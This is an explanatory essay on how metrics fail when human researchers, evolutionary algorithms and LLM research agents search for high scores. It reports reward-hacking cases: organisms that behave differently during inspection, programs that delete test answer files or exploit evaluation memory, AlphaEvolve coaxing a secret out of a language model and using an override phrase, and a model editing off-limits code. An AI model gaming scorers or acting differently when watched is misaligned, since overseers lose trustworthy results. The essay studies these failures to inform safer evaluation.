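# Tacit constraints on the search for high scores: human researchers, evolutionary algorithms and AI research agents

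## How a score can rise while the goal is missed

A research metric is a number that researchers use to score solutions to a problem. It usually stands in for a goal that is harder to measure, as a school's exam results stand in for what its pupils have learned. A degenerate solution scores well on the metric but doesn't achieve the goal. Human researchers leave many such solutions untried because they look too silly to test, go against the common understanding of what the test is for, or would ruin a career if discovered. These unwritten limits on what a researcher will try or submit are tacit constraints. They affect how far anyone can trust a score, which matters more now that computer programs do part of the search. Algorithms modelled on evolution have searched for high scores for decades, and agents built on language models have recently begun to do research with little human input.

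### A digit reader and its test set

A program that reads handwritten digits is a classifier, which takes an input (an image) and returns a label (a digit from 0 to 9). Its developers want it to read digits that nobody has written yet. They cannot measure that directly, so they divide a collection of labelled images into a training set and a test set, train the program on the first, and count the share of correct answers on the second. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. A benchmark is a dataset and a metric that many researchers share in this way. The best-known one for digits is MNIST, which researchers used for some years to test new techniques. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), methods now reach about 99.87% on it, and the field considers it solved.

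The test set is a held-out test: data or tasks kept from the searcher, which allow someone to check whether a gain is real.

A team can raise its score on a digit-reading test by building a better classifier. It can also store the test labels, so that the program looks up each test image in a list and prints the stored answer. The program then scores 100% but cannot read new digits. Or the team can leave the classifier unchanged and edit the scoring program to count every answer as correct. The lookup list and the edited scorer are degenerate solutions, and each relies on an exploit, meaning the particular flaw in a metric, dataset or scoring program that a degenerate solution uses. Here the flaws are that the team can access the test labels and overwrite the scoring file.

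The first of these flaws is common. In an essay with the same title as the book, *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Hardt writes that the rule in statistics was to lock test sets in a vault, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet.

Labels can leak through the score even when nobody looks at them. Suppose the task is to tell odd digits from even ones in 4,000 test images, and the organisers return a score for every submission. A contestant submits 700 lists of random answers, keeps the half or so that score above 50%, and answers each image by majority vote among those lists. The lists kept score about 50.6% on average, and the vote combines their small advantages. The combined answers score about 59% on those 4,000 images and 50% on any others.

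An exploit can also arise without anyone planning it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a study of classifiers trained to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. The classifiers raised their scores by identifying scans from hospitals with higher pneumonia rates, but they did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

Reward hacking means raising a score in a way that the task's designer did not intend, whether or not the searcher meant to cheat. NIST, the US standards agency, takes this view in guidance from November 2025 on AI models that cheat in evaluations. NIST holds that a measurement's validity depends on whether the solution violates the evaluator's intent, and it treats what the model understood as a separate issue.

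A held-out test exposes the lookup list because fresh digits are not on it. It exposes an edited scorer only if somebody scores the fresh digits with an unedited copy of the scorer.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is that a number can track a goal well while nobody is trying to raise it, then stop tracking the goal once people try. Charles Goodhart, an economist and Chief Adviser to the Bank of England, wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the full sentence. The law grew out of the case of the money supply, which had kept a fairly stable relation to prices and economic activity. That relation broke down when policymakers targeted the money supply in the hope of steering prices and activity (*goodhart as epistemologist*, a blog essay).

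Goodhart's law is about stand-ins, numbers that people use because they cannot observe the thing they care about. Most people know it as the slogan "when a measure becomes a target it ceases to be a good measure". The wording is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who, as McIntyre (2000) notes, was following Keith Hoskin. The slogan is too strong, because a thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, and the temperature remains a good measure. Another essay on the same blog, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, adds that Goodhart advised on the 1989 New Zealand law that began modern inflation targeting, which suggests that he did not oppose targets in general.

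Manheim and Garrabrant describe several ways for the link between metric and goal to break. In the mildest, they write the metric as the goal plus a random error, M = G + error, so selecting for a high M partly selects for a lucky error. If 100 classifiers would each read 95% of new digits correctly, and each is tested on its own sample of 10,000 images, the best will score around 95.5% by luck alone. At the other extreme, someone sets the metric directly. Their example is a teacher who changes the grades without improving learning. Editing the scorer likewise changes the score without advancing the goal.

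### The metric and the solutions people try

A metric's reliability depends on which solutions people try, as well as on how its designers wrote it. Four solutions to the digit task, with invented but reasonable figures, illustrate this.

| Solution | Score on the test set | Accuracy on new digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 95% | 95% |
| Better classifier | 98% | 98% |
| Lookup list of test answers, guessing otherwise | 100% | 10% |
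| Ordinary classifier with an edited scorer | 100% | 95% |

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define hackability exactly in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A metric M and a goal G are hackable, relative to a given set of solutions, if the set contains two solutions A and B where B scores higher on the metric but A meets the goal better, that is, M(A) < M(B) and G(A) > G(B). With all four rows in the set, the digit metric is hackable, because the lookup list outscores the better classifier but is far worse at reading digits. Without the last two rows, the set contains no such pair, so the same metric is not hackable.

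Skalse and colleagues prove that such a pair always exists when the set contains every possible way of acting, including randomised ones, unless M and G rank everything identically or one of them is constant.

In practice, people try far fewer things than they could. On Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, entrants see their score on a public part of the test set after each submission, and a private part decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores across 120 competitions. If entrants had been fitting their submissions to the public part, as the contestant with the random lists does, public scores would have been higher than private ones, but mostly they were not. Even among the top submissions, the effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions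 had very small test sets or an uneven split between the two parts, which some entrants exploited. The finding is somewhat weaker evidence of human restraint than it looks, because a high public score did not win a prize. Still, public scores remained mostly reliable through thousands of real submissions, even though a few hundred random guesses could have inflated them.

### How programs search

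Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate solutions. It scores each one with a metric called the fitness function, discards the worst, replaces them with altered copies of the best, and repeats. For the digit reader, a candidate might be the list of numbers that determines the classifier's behaviour, and an alteration might be a small random change to a few of them. Nothing in the procedure refers to digits or reading, so a change that raises the score survives no matter how it raises it. The results can be odd. Skalse and colleagues mention an evolved circuit that was supposed to contain its own oscillator but instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers.

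Reinforcement learning trains a single system by scoring what it does. The system's policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A reward function turns the outcome of its actions into a number, and training makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version for language models that do research. The model makes four attempts at the same question, and the training program scores each one, subtracts the average of the four scores and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose four attempts at a digit reader score 90, 92, 94 and 100, and only the last got its score by reading the test labels. The average is 94 and the standard deviation about 3.7, so the attempts receive −1.1, −0.5, 0 and +1.6. The update makes the two lowest-scoring attempts less likely and label-reading more likely. This change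 stays in the model and can carry over to other tasks.

An AI research agent is a language model that plans, codes, runs experiments and submits results with little human input. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one that starts from existing code, a metric and a budget in dollars. It drafts new solutions, debugs the ones that crash and improves the promising ones, seeing a score after each run. When the budget runs out, it submits one solution of its choice, which the researchers score on private data. Autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, is a simpler loop of code changes, short training runs and measured improvements, as *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) summarises it. In the similar loop of *Agentic-imodels* (2026), the agent typically completed 50 to 200 iterations. One experimental set-up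 in *BAITBENCH* (2026) closely resembles the digit reader. The agent gets training data, a solution file to edit, a scorer that it can run but not change, and a public test set that includes the answers. Its instructions forbid it to use those answers except through the scorer.

### What stops a person

When a human researcher does the agent's task, three tacit constraints narrow the search. A plausibility prior is the researcher's expectation, before testing, of which ideas could work for the right reason. Under norms about the spirit of a benchmark, the researcher is expected to follow the written rules and also respect what the benchmark's designers and users take a good score to show. Reputational damage is the loss of standing, work or trust that follows when someone discovers a breach.

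The plausibility prior keeps people from trying the 700 random lists. Somebody who wants to read handwriting does not think of submitting noise, or of checking whether an image's position in the folder predicts its label, so they do not need scruples to avoid testing either idea.

The researcher can see that the lookup list would work. Hardly anyone would submit something that crude, but a milder version is to add the test images and their labels to the training data. The written rules of an old benchmark may not mention this. The researcher refrains because of the spirit of the benchmark, the shared understanding that the score should show how the program does on digits it was not trained on. To someone who accepts that, a score obtained by training on the test images is worthless even if nobody checks.

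Editing the scorer violates the same understanding, and even a researcher who does not care about that has reason to fear being caught. A colleague who runs the code with the original scorer will get a different score and start to question the researcher's earlier papers.

More than one constraint can discourage the same solution. Fear of exposure, for instance, also discourages people from training on test labels. Some failures occur despite all three constraints. If 100 classifiers are equally good, the one that scores highest by luck looks like good work, even to its author. In the X-ray case, the model learned the hospital cue during training, so no researcher had to find the idea plausible or decent before the model used it.

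Plain evolutionary search has no expectations about handwriting, no shared understanding with other users of a benchmark and no career to lose. It is less clear whether a language model lacks these limits too, because it has learned from a great deal of text by people who observed them. Designers of research tasks for agents do not rely on the model having learned them. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of seven research problems, gives every agent written rules against touching the evaluation script, using the internet or leaving its own directory, and its designers audit the logs and disqualify runs that break them. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the validation code sits in a separate file that the program running the experiments cannot open or change. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Li, Jin and colleagues had agents write benchmarks that other models should find hard. They point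 out that an agent scored only on the solvers' failures could make the tasks impossible, so they added a review for feasibility.

Such precautions reflect what designers fear and are only weak evidence of what agents lack. According to *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026), how agents respond to incentives and form informal conventions "remains an empirical question". Does automated search contain anything that serves the same function as these three constraints do among people?

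## What evolutionary search did with its fitness functions

Researchers who work with evolutionary search have told each other stories for decades about fitness functions that went wrong. Few of these stories reached print, because when a run exploited a bug, the researchers usually fixed the bug and published a later run. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) wrote *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* to collect the stories before people forgot them. They sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and selected a "greatest hits" from them. The contributors they selected became co-authors, so the accounts come from the people who ran the experiments. According to a blog post with the same title, the first version had 27 anecdotes. The 2020 journal version has 32, from more than 50 researchers.

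The collection has four groups. "Misspecified fitness functions" covers cases where the metric rewarded something other than what the researcher wanted. "Unintended debugging" covers candidates, most of which scored well through a bug in a simulator or a game. The other two groups cover legitimate solutions that went beyond what the researchers expected, and results that resemble something in nature.

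### Falling instead of walking

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with joints driven by small neural networks. Sims wanted them to move across land with limbs or snakelike motions. The fitness function was a creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The winning creatures were tall and rigid, and they fell over, which turned their potential energy into speed. Some somersaulted as they fell and got a little farther. Sims fixed this by letting each creature collapse and settle before scoring began.

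Peter Krcah later bred similar creatures to jump, and repairing the fitness function once was not enough. His first fitness function was the greatest height a creature's centre of gravity reached. It mostly produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, and occasionally a tall tower that never moved. Krcah switched to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started nearest the ground, which a tower cannot raise by standing still. Some of the new creatures scored almost ten times better. They were long thin poles with a few large blocks on top, and they kicked off the ground and toppled head first, so the foot swung up into the air as the rest came down.

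A human designer could easily think of a creature that falls over, but would reject the idea because they know that someone who asks for a walking creature does not want one that topples.

### Passing the tests without repairing the program

GenProg is a program that repairs other programs. The user supplies faulty code and a set of tests. GenProg then evolves altered versions of the code, and a version's fitness is the number of tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order.

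In other experiments, the tests compared each version's output with the correct output, stored in text files. After several generations, many programs that were plainly still broken suddenly got perfect scores. One version had deleted the files, and with nothing to compare against, the test code gave full marks to that version and all the others. In another project, the fitness function limited how much processor time a version could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since a sleeping program uses none. Each time, the researchers changed the fitness function or banned the behaviour, and they eventually got working repairs.

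Lehman and colleagues remark that people write such tests with human programmers in mind. The sorting test could have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input, but human programmers hardly need that rule, because nobody trying to fix a sorting routine expects it to work better with no output. Their plausibility prior excludes a solution that the test would accept. By contrast, a programmer might well see that deleting the answer files would work, but would also see that it is sabotage and that a colleague who found the files missing would ask who was responsible.

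### Organisms that played dead

Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for space in a computer. Organisms that perform certain computing tasks run faster and so replicate faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms become robust to harmful mutations, which required stopping the replication rate from improving. So Ofria added a filter that paused the system whenever a mutation occurred, measured how fast the mutant replicated in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent.

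Replication rates stayed flat for a while and then began to climb. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some mutants passed the test by not replicating when those inputs appeared, then replicated quickly in the main population. Ofria changed the test inputs to match the random ones of the normal environment. Rates still rose, because organisms now performed the tasks that sped up replication only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it had an advantage afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test. He instead tracked replication rates along each line of descent in the live population and removed any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

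A person who behaves well only during an inspection knows that this defeats its purpose, and risks disgrace if it comes out, but the organisms had no notion of an inspection. The filter removed every mutant that was fast under the test inputs, so the only fast mutants left were those that happened to be slower under those inputs.

### The aircraft brake and the heap of rocks

When an aircraft lands on a carrier, its hook catches a cable that brings it to a stop. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that would brake the aircraft by varying the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. The aircraft had to stop quickly but safely, and a program scored well if the simulator reported low mechanical stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected a slow search, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

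Feldt could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. It stored forces in a format with a largest possible value, and anything larger rolled over to zero, as a five-digit mileage counter goes from 99,999 to 00000. The winning programs braked so hard that the simulator sometimes recorded no force, and therefore no stress. Lehman and colleagues do not say how Feldt patched this, but they report that it led to early work on deliberately using evolutionary search to find software bugs.

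A human engineer's sense of what is plausible would have kept them from exploiting the simulator. An engineer who wanted to stop an aircraft gently would not try pulling as hard as the software allows, except perhaps to test the simulator.

In a similar case from Marc Schoenauer, the task was to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of controlled explosions, and the fitness function was a standard criterion in geology. The search found layouts with very high scores, but an expert saw chaotic piles of many-sided rocks and judged that they could not be accepted as a solution "by anyone having even the smallest experience in seismic data". Another search, for lens systems, beat the best known designs by a factor of two, but one lens in its system was more than 20 metres thick. Lehman and colleagues conclude that fitness functions often leave out the implicit knowledge of experts, who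 never thought to penalise solutions they find ridiculous. Geologists had presumably used the criterion for years without trouble because they scored only layouts that a geologist would draw.

### Walking on elbows

The same prior can also keep people from good ideas. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to recover from a broken leg or motor in under two minutes. They planned to evolve many different gaits in simulation first, so that the damaged robot could try a few and keep one that worked. They sorted the gaits by the fraction of time each foot touched the ground, and the search kept the fastest gait it found for each combination.

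One combination required all six feet to touch the ground 0% of the time. The team assumed this slot would stay empty, but the search filled it. The video showed the robot on its back, walking on its elbows with its feet in the air. Lehman and colleagues class this as a valid solution, and nothing needed fixing, because the aim was to find gaits for a robot that could not use its feet normally. A human designer would probably have skipped the slot as impossible.

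An implausible result can look like an exploit and still be sound. Babak Hodjat's system evolved a set of rules for routing a signal that seemed too short to do the job. The experimenters suspected a bug in the fitness calculation, and they had to test the rules on every possible case to distinguish the result from an exploit like Feldt's brake. The rules worked in every case. They were shorter than the experimenters had thought possible because they relied on the order in which the software evaluated them.

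### Why loopholes win

As with the digit reader, the search changes programs at random, regardless of their purpose, and selects them only by score. It therefore keeps any degenerate solution it finds that scores higher than solutions that do the task as intended.

Evolutionary search often finds the degenerate solution first. Lehman and colleagues write that exploiting a loophole is often "functionally simpler" than achieving the goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sorting program needs three particular corrections, none of which helps alone, and that random change makes each one once in 1,000 copies. All three occur together once in a billion copies. If a single change is enough to make the program return an empty list, that change occurs once in 1,000 copies.

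Kai Olav Ellefsen and colleagues evolved neural networks that had to learn, within one lifetime, which objects were food and which were poison. Some high-scoring networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor input. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network only had to do the opposite of whatever it had done last. They fixed this by shuffling the order. As with the chest X-ray classifiers, the flaw lay in the data and nobody had noticed it, so none of the three tacit constraints would have prevented the problem.

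Once an exploit appears, selection multiplies it. In a population of 1,000 where each generation keeps the better half and copies every survivor once, a single candidate with an unbeatable score becomes 2, then 4, then 8, and its descendants fill the population after ten generations. A trick can spread among human researchers too, but each person who adopts it has to decide that it is acceptable.

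### How much the anecdotes prove

The collection shows that these things happened to competent people on many kinds of task, but it cannot show how often. Contributors sent in what had surprised them, the organisers kept roughly the best third, and nobody counted the ordinary runs in which the fitness function worked. Lehman and colleagues think that a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they selected is "likely the most common way" researchers in the field are surprised. This compares the gap only with other sources of surprise, and they suggest surveying practitioners to find out how common surprise is.

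Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind called the same phenomenon specification gaming in 2020, and they keep a public list of examples from across machine learning. The list has the same weakness, because people add cases that strike them as odd.

The published record probably understates the problem, whereas a collection of anecdotes overstates it. Papers by convention describe the final successful experiment as if it were the only one, which hides the exploits that researchers found and patched along the way. According to Lehman and colleagues, experienced researchers get better at anticipating exploits, but even they still get comical results when they start on a new simulation.

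### A language model in place of random changes

Most random changes to a program break it. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, has a language model write the changes instead. It keeps a population of programs, shows the model some of the better ones and asks for altered versions. An evaluator, usually written by the user, runs each version and returns a score. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports AlphaEvolve's results on 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on the rest.

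Georgiev and colleagues also report a "cheating phenomenon". The mathematician Terence Tao, one of those colleagues, wrote in a blog post, *math discovery at scale* (2025), that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in the code that checked its answers. The high-scoring answers met the code's conditions but "were not in the spirit of the actual problem".

One of the problems, posed by Paul Erdős, is whether every convex polygon has a corner with no four other corners at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a polygon in which every corner has four others at the same distance. Computers store distances with limited precision, so the first checker treated distances as equal if they agreed to many decimal places. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same spot, so the differences between distances were too small for the checker to detect. In the final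 version, the researchers scaled every polygon to the same width and divided its error by the square of its shortest side, so a shortest side of 0.001 multiplied the error by a million. With that score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every corner had three others at the same distance, but none in which every corner had four.

Another problem asks for the largest sofa that can go around a right-angled corner in a corridor. A program proposes a route as a list of positions, and a checker that tests only those positions will miss a collision between them. To prevent this, the mathematicians counted only the parts of a sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. AlphaEvolve then came within 0.02% of the best possible sofa. For a three-dimensional version, it found a sofa with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the better of two earlier candidates.

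These repairs took a "non-trivial amount of human effort", according to Tao. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve on three other problems, lists designing scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics" as one of the mathematician's remaining jobs.

Stating a requirement in the prompt did not replace that work. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Georgiev and colleagues wrote in the prompt that the construction had to work for grids of every size, but they scored it only on sizes that are perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found optimal tilings for those sizes but performed inconsistently on others.

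Some of the exploits would have been nearly impossible to reach through random changes. In one game, AlphaEvolve had to write programs that identified a hidden mathematical function, partly by questioning a cheap language model that had been given the answer and instructed never to reveal it. Eventually the programs phrased their questions in a form that made the model reveal it anyway. When asked whether the function was periodic, for example, the model might begin its reply by writing out the formula. From then on, the top programs differed mainly in how fast they could get such a reply. The researchers restricted the model to answering "yes" or "no". In a logic puzzle, language models played guards, some of whom had to lie. A reader's comment on Tao's post quotes a winning program that told a guard "a critical system override is now in effect" and ordered it to tell the truth. The model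 that wrote this program had presumably been trained on many examples of people trying the same thing on chatbots.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write CUDA kernels, the small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. Sakana claimed its kernels were 10 to 100 times faster than the ordinary ones in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. According to Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the speed came from a flaw in the evaluation code.

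Sakana confirmed this within days. In a statement quoted by the news site Hackster in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company admitted that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Sakana apologised and tightened its evaluation.

*KernelBench v0.1*, by Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, which maintains a benchmark for such kernels, explains how a trick of this kind can work. The evaluation code reads a kernel's output from memory that may still hold the right answer from an earlier computation. A kernel that does nothing leaves that answer in place, so it passes, and it is extremely fast. Sakana has since built a stricter benchmark, and concedes in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* that existing ones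 "suffer from exploitable loopholes".

A human engineer who measured a hundredfold speedup over a heavily optimised library would probably suspect the measurement, as Feldt did with the brake. Sakana's staff published such a result when they should have recognised it as implausible, as the outside reader did.

### Counting the exploits

In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) examined 600 runs in which a language model, GPT-5 mini, proposed the changes. There were 40 runs for each combination of five tasks and three search methods. They mainly studied the cost of such searches, but they also checked whether the best program of each run had done its task. On one task, scheduling 300 transactions, the top program had scheduled only three of them, yet it scored five times as high as the best program from independent sampling, in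 which the model writes each program afresh.

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program failed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling transactions | A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Planning data broadcasts | A plan that sends no data | 2 of 113 |
| Planning data broadcasts | A plan that misstates its own price | 2 of 113 |
| Serving a language model | A server that answers 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
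| Packing circles | Nothing degenerate | 0 of 120 |
| Placing points to avoid small triangles | Nothing degenerate | 0 of 120 |

Most runs did not exploit the scorer, even where it had a flaw. The two tasks with no failures are the ones whose scorers check the output themselves. But when researchers report the best program from many runs, that program is likely to be an exploit even if exploits are rare. When Oved and colleagues removed the degenerate schedules, the fivefold advantage of the leading method fell to 2%. Selection also multiplied exploits within runs. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates got its score.

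When Oved and colleagues repeated the scheduling task with another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 winning programs they checked had placed every transaction. With so few exploits in either set, it is hard to tell whether Gemini 2.5 Flash is less prone to produce exploits or the other model found one by chance.

Other recent cases look more like ordinary programming errors than cunning. *Vulcan* (2025) describes a search for rules that decide what a computer's cache, its small fast memory, should keep. The language model had to state how much extra memory each rule used for its own records, and it consistently understated the amount. After 50 rounds the rules seemed to beat a simple baseline by 3 to 5.1%, but part of that gain came from the understatement, because selection kept the errors that raised the score.

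*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules that choose a limited number of entries to keep in the cache where a language model stores what it has read. Two evolved rules kept every entry, and the evaluator did not check how many entries they kept. The researchers added that check and ran the tests again. In a later run, a high-scoring program had changed code that was supposed to be off limits, so the researchers discarded it and reported an earlier program. Markers in the file showed which part the model could edit, but the search software did not enforce them and its standard prompt did not mention them. The model had not been told about the restriction, so this case gives little evidence about whether it would have obeyed if told.

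In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) try to stop exploits before they spread. After a candidate passes the evaluation, a separate agent reads its code and judges whether it solves the problem or games the scorer. Candidates that fail cannot become parents.

### What the language model changed

A language model's changes to the code are informed rather than blind. Georgiev and colleagues say they draw on the logic of the parent programs and on the user's advice. On well-known problems AlphaEvolve often guessed the best known answer almost at once, and Tao and colleagues had to disguise the problem to make it try anything else. This resembles a plausibility prior, and like a student's, it comes from what earlier mathematicians wrote down. It may be why most of the runs that Oved and colleagues checked were honest.

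However, the prior only affects what the model proposes. The selection step is the same as the one Sims and Feldt used, and it keeps whatever scores well. Tao points out that this makes the model's errors useful, since bad ideas drop out and a few odd ones open up new kinds of solution. An exploit is an odd idea that scores well, so it also survives, and from then on the model's prompt includes it as an example of a good program. A human researcher applies their prior again when they see the result, and if it looks suspicious, they wonder what is wrong with it.

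The model's only information about the spirit of the task comes from the prompt, and selection can override even that, as it did with the tilings. In the Sakana case, the damage to reputation fell on the company, because the program that wrote the kernels had no reputation to damage.

It is still unclear how much a language model reduces the number of exploits compared with random changes. A direct test would run both against the same flawed scorer and count the exploits from each. None of these works includes such a test, and the older anecdotes lack the total number of runs needed for a comparison.

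## Plausibility priors: ideas that never get tried because they look wrong

A language model might improve on random changes if it has some sense of which changes are worth making. Human researchers have that sense, so they don't try most degenerate solutions, even when no one has forbidden them.

An idea's plausibility prior is the probability a researcher assigns, before any test, that the idea will advance the goal, whatever it does to the metric. For the lookup list of test answers, this probability is close to zero.

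A low prior keeps most implausible ideas from occurring to anyone and makes the rest look like a waste of time. If a test takes one day and success would save 20 days of work, the test is worth running only when the chance of success is above 5%.

A norm, by contrast, forbids an idea that somebody has already had. If the organisers of a competition lifted every restriction, some entrants would start training on the test images, because only a norm had stopped them. Hardly anyone would start renaming the image files to improve accuracy, since permission does not make that more likely to work. A convincing demonstration that renaming helped would lead people to try it, but proof that training on test images raises the score would not change the norm against it.

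The plausibility prior deters only people who want what the score is meant to measure. Someone who would settle for a high score has good reason to try the lookup list, and only a norm or the fear of exposure can stop them.

### Judgement that nobody can write down

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, held that "we know more than we can tell". *An Example of the Good Life*, in the London Review of Books, illustrates this with cyclists, who cannot write instructions that would let a non-cyclist get on and ride off. Polanyi thought that no formal method captures how to do research either, and that an apprentice learns it by watching and doing.

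In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) named plausibility as the first requirement for scientists to accept a contribution. Journals often refuse papers whose conclusions look unsound in the light of current knowledge, and few laboratories would take on a student of extrasensory perception. In 1947 the physicist Lord Rayleigh published experiments in which hydrogen atoms seemed to pass surprisingly large amounts of energy to a metal wire. If true, this would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of atomic fission. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault in the experiment, but none of them believed the result or thought the experiment worth repeating. Polanyi concluded that they had apparently missed nothing by ignoring it.

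In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn named five standards by which scientists judge theories: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He regarded them as values that guide a choice without dictating it. Two people can both value simplicity and disagree about what is simple. One may judge the simplicity of a digit reader by the length of its code, another by how many adjustable numbers it has.

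Therefore, the designer of a metric like the one that failed to exclude Schoenauer's heaps of rock cannot simply copy the experts' prior into the formula.

### A video game without familiar objects

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much people depend on such expectations. They built a browser game in which a small figure must fetch a key and reach a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They then made altered versions, mostly by redrawing the game to hide what things were, and kept the layout, reward and shortest route the same. Each version had 120 new players, who knew only that they should finish quickly using the arrow keys.

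| Change to the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
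| Plain blocks replace the objects, among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual cues are hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door. When the key and door were shown as plain blocks, only 42 of 120 players did, because nothing suggested that one block would open the other. When all the visual cues were hidden, players moved almost at random, and so many gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the payment from $1 to $2.25.

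The full game was too hard for the learning algorithms of the time, so Dubey and colleagues tested one on a smaller game with similar changes. It used reinforcement learning with a bonus for exploring, and it started with no knowledge of keys or ladders. Disguising the objects, hiding them among decoys or disguising the empty space did not significantly affect its performance. But it needed nearly twice as many moves when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. The researchers attributed this to the design of its neural network, which treats similar-looking patches of the screen in similar ways. So the algorithm did have one prior, which engineers had built in. Without the others, it needed about four million key presses to finish the small game, while people needed about 3,000.

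### What the prior hides

The same expectations can lead people to miss rewards. In another of these games, a robot and a princess stood on a screen with rewards hidden in the empty space. Thirty players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

Dubey and colleagues present this as a drawback of strong priors, which is right if the designer wanted players to find the hidden rewards. If the designer wanted the robot to reach the princess, the random program had found a degenerate solution, and the same prior would have kept players away from it.

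Scientists have also dismissed correct results. In 1982 the materials scientist Dan Shechtman saw a crystal produce a diffraction pattern with tenfold symmetry. A regularly repeating structure cannot produce such a pattern, and crystallographers assumed that every crystal repeats. The head of Shechtman's research group handed him a textbook and later asked him to leave the group. Shechtman got the result published only in 1984, and he won the 2011 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Polanyi conceded that scientific opinion can suppress good unorthodox work for a time, but he thought the risk worth taking to keep out cranks. However, Rayleigh's colleagues and Shechtman's were using the same kind of judgement, and only later work could show which of them were right.

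Priors are also much better at excluding absurd ideas than at ranking sensible ones. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took 45 pairs of competing ideas from published papers on language processing. Five experts on the topic predicted which idea in each pair had done better on a set of benchmarks. Their majority vote was right for 22 of the 45 pairs, no better than chance. Somebody had already thought each idea worth implementing and had published the result, so the pairs contained nothing as absurd as a sorting program that returns an empty list, and the experts' priors could exclude little.

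### Language models as forecasters

On the same test, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored close to chance on the full set of 1,585 pairs. After Wen, Si and colleagues trained it on 6,000 earlier pairs with known outcomes and let it search older papers, it got 77% of the full set right, and 29 of the 45 pairs the experts had judged.

Newer models can forecast results without that training. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, a model predicted how much each proposed change would help before seeing the experiment's result. The score was the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, which is 1 when the two orders match and 0 when they are unrelated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.51 across five research settings with no past experiments to consult, and 0.77 with records from the same setting.

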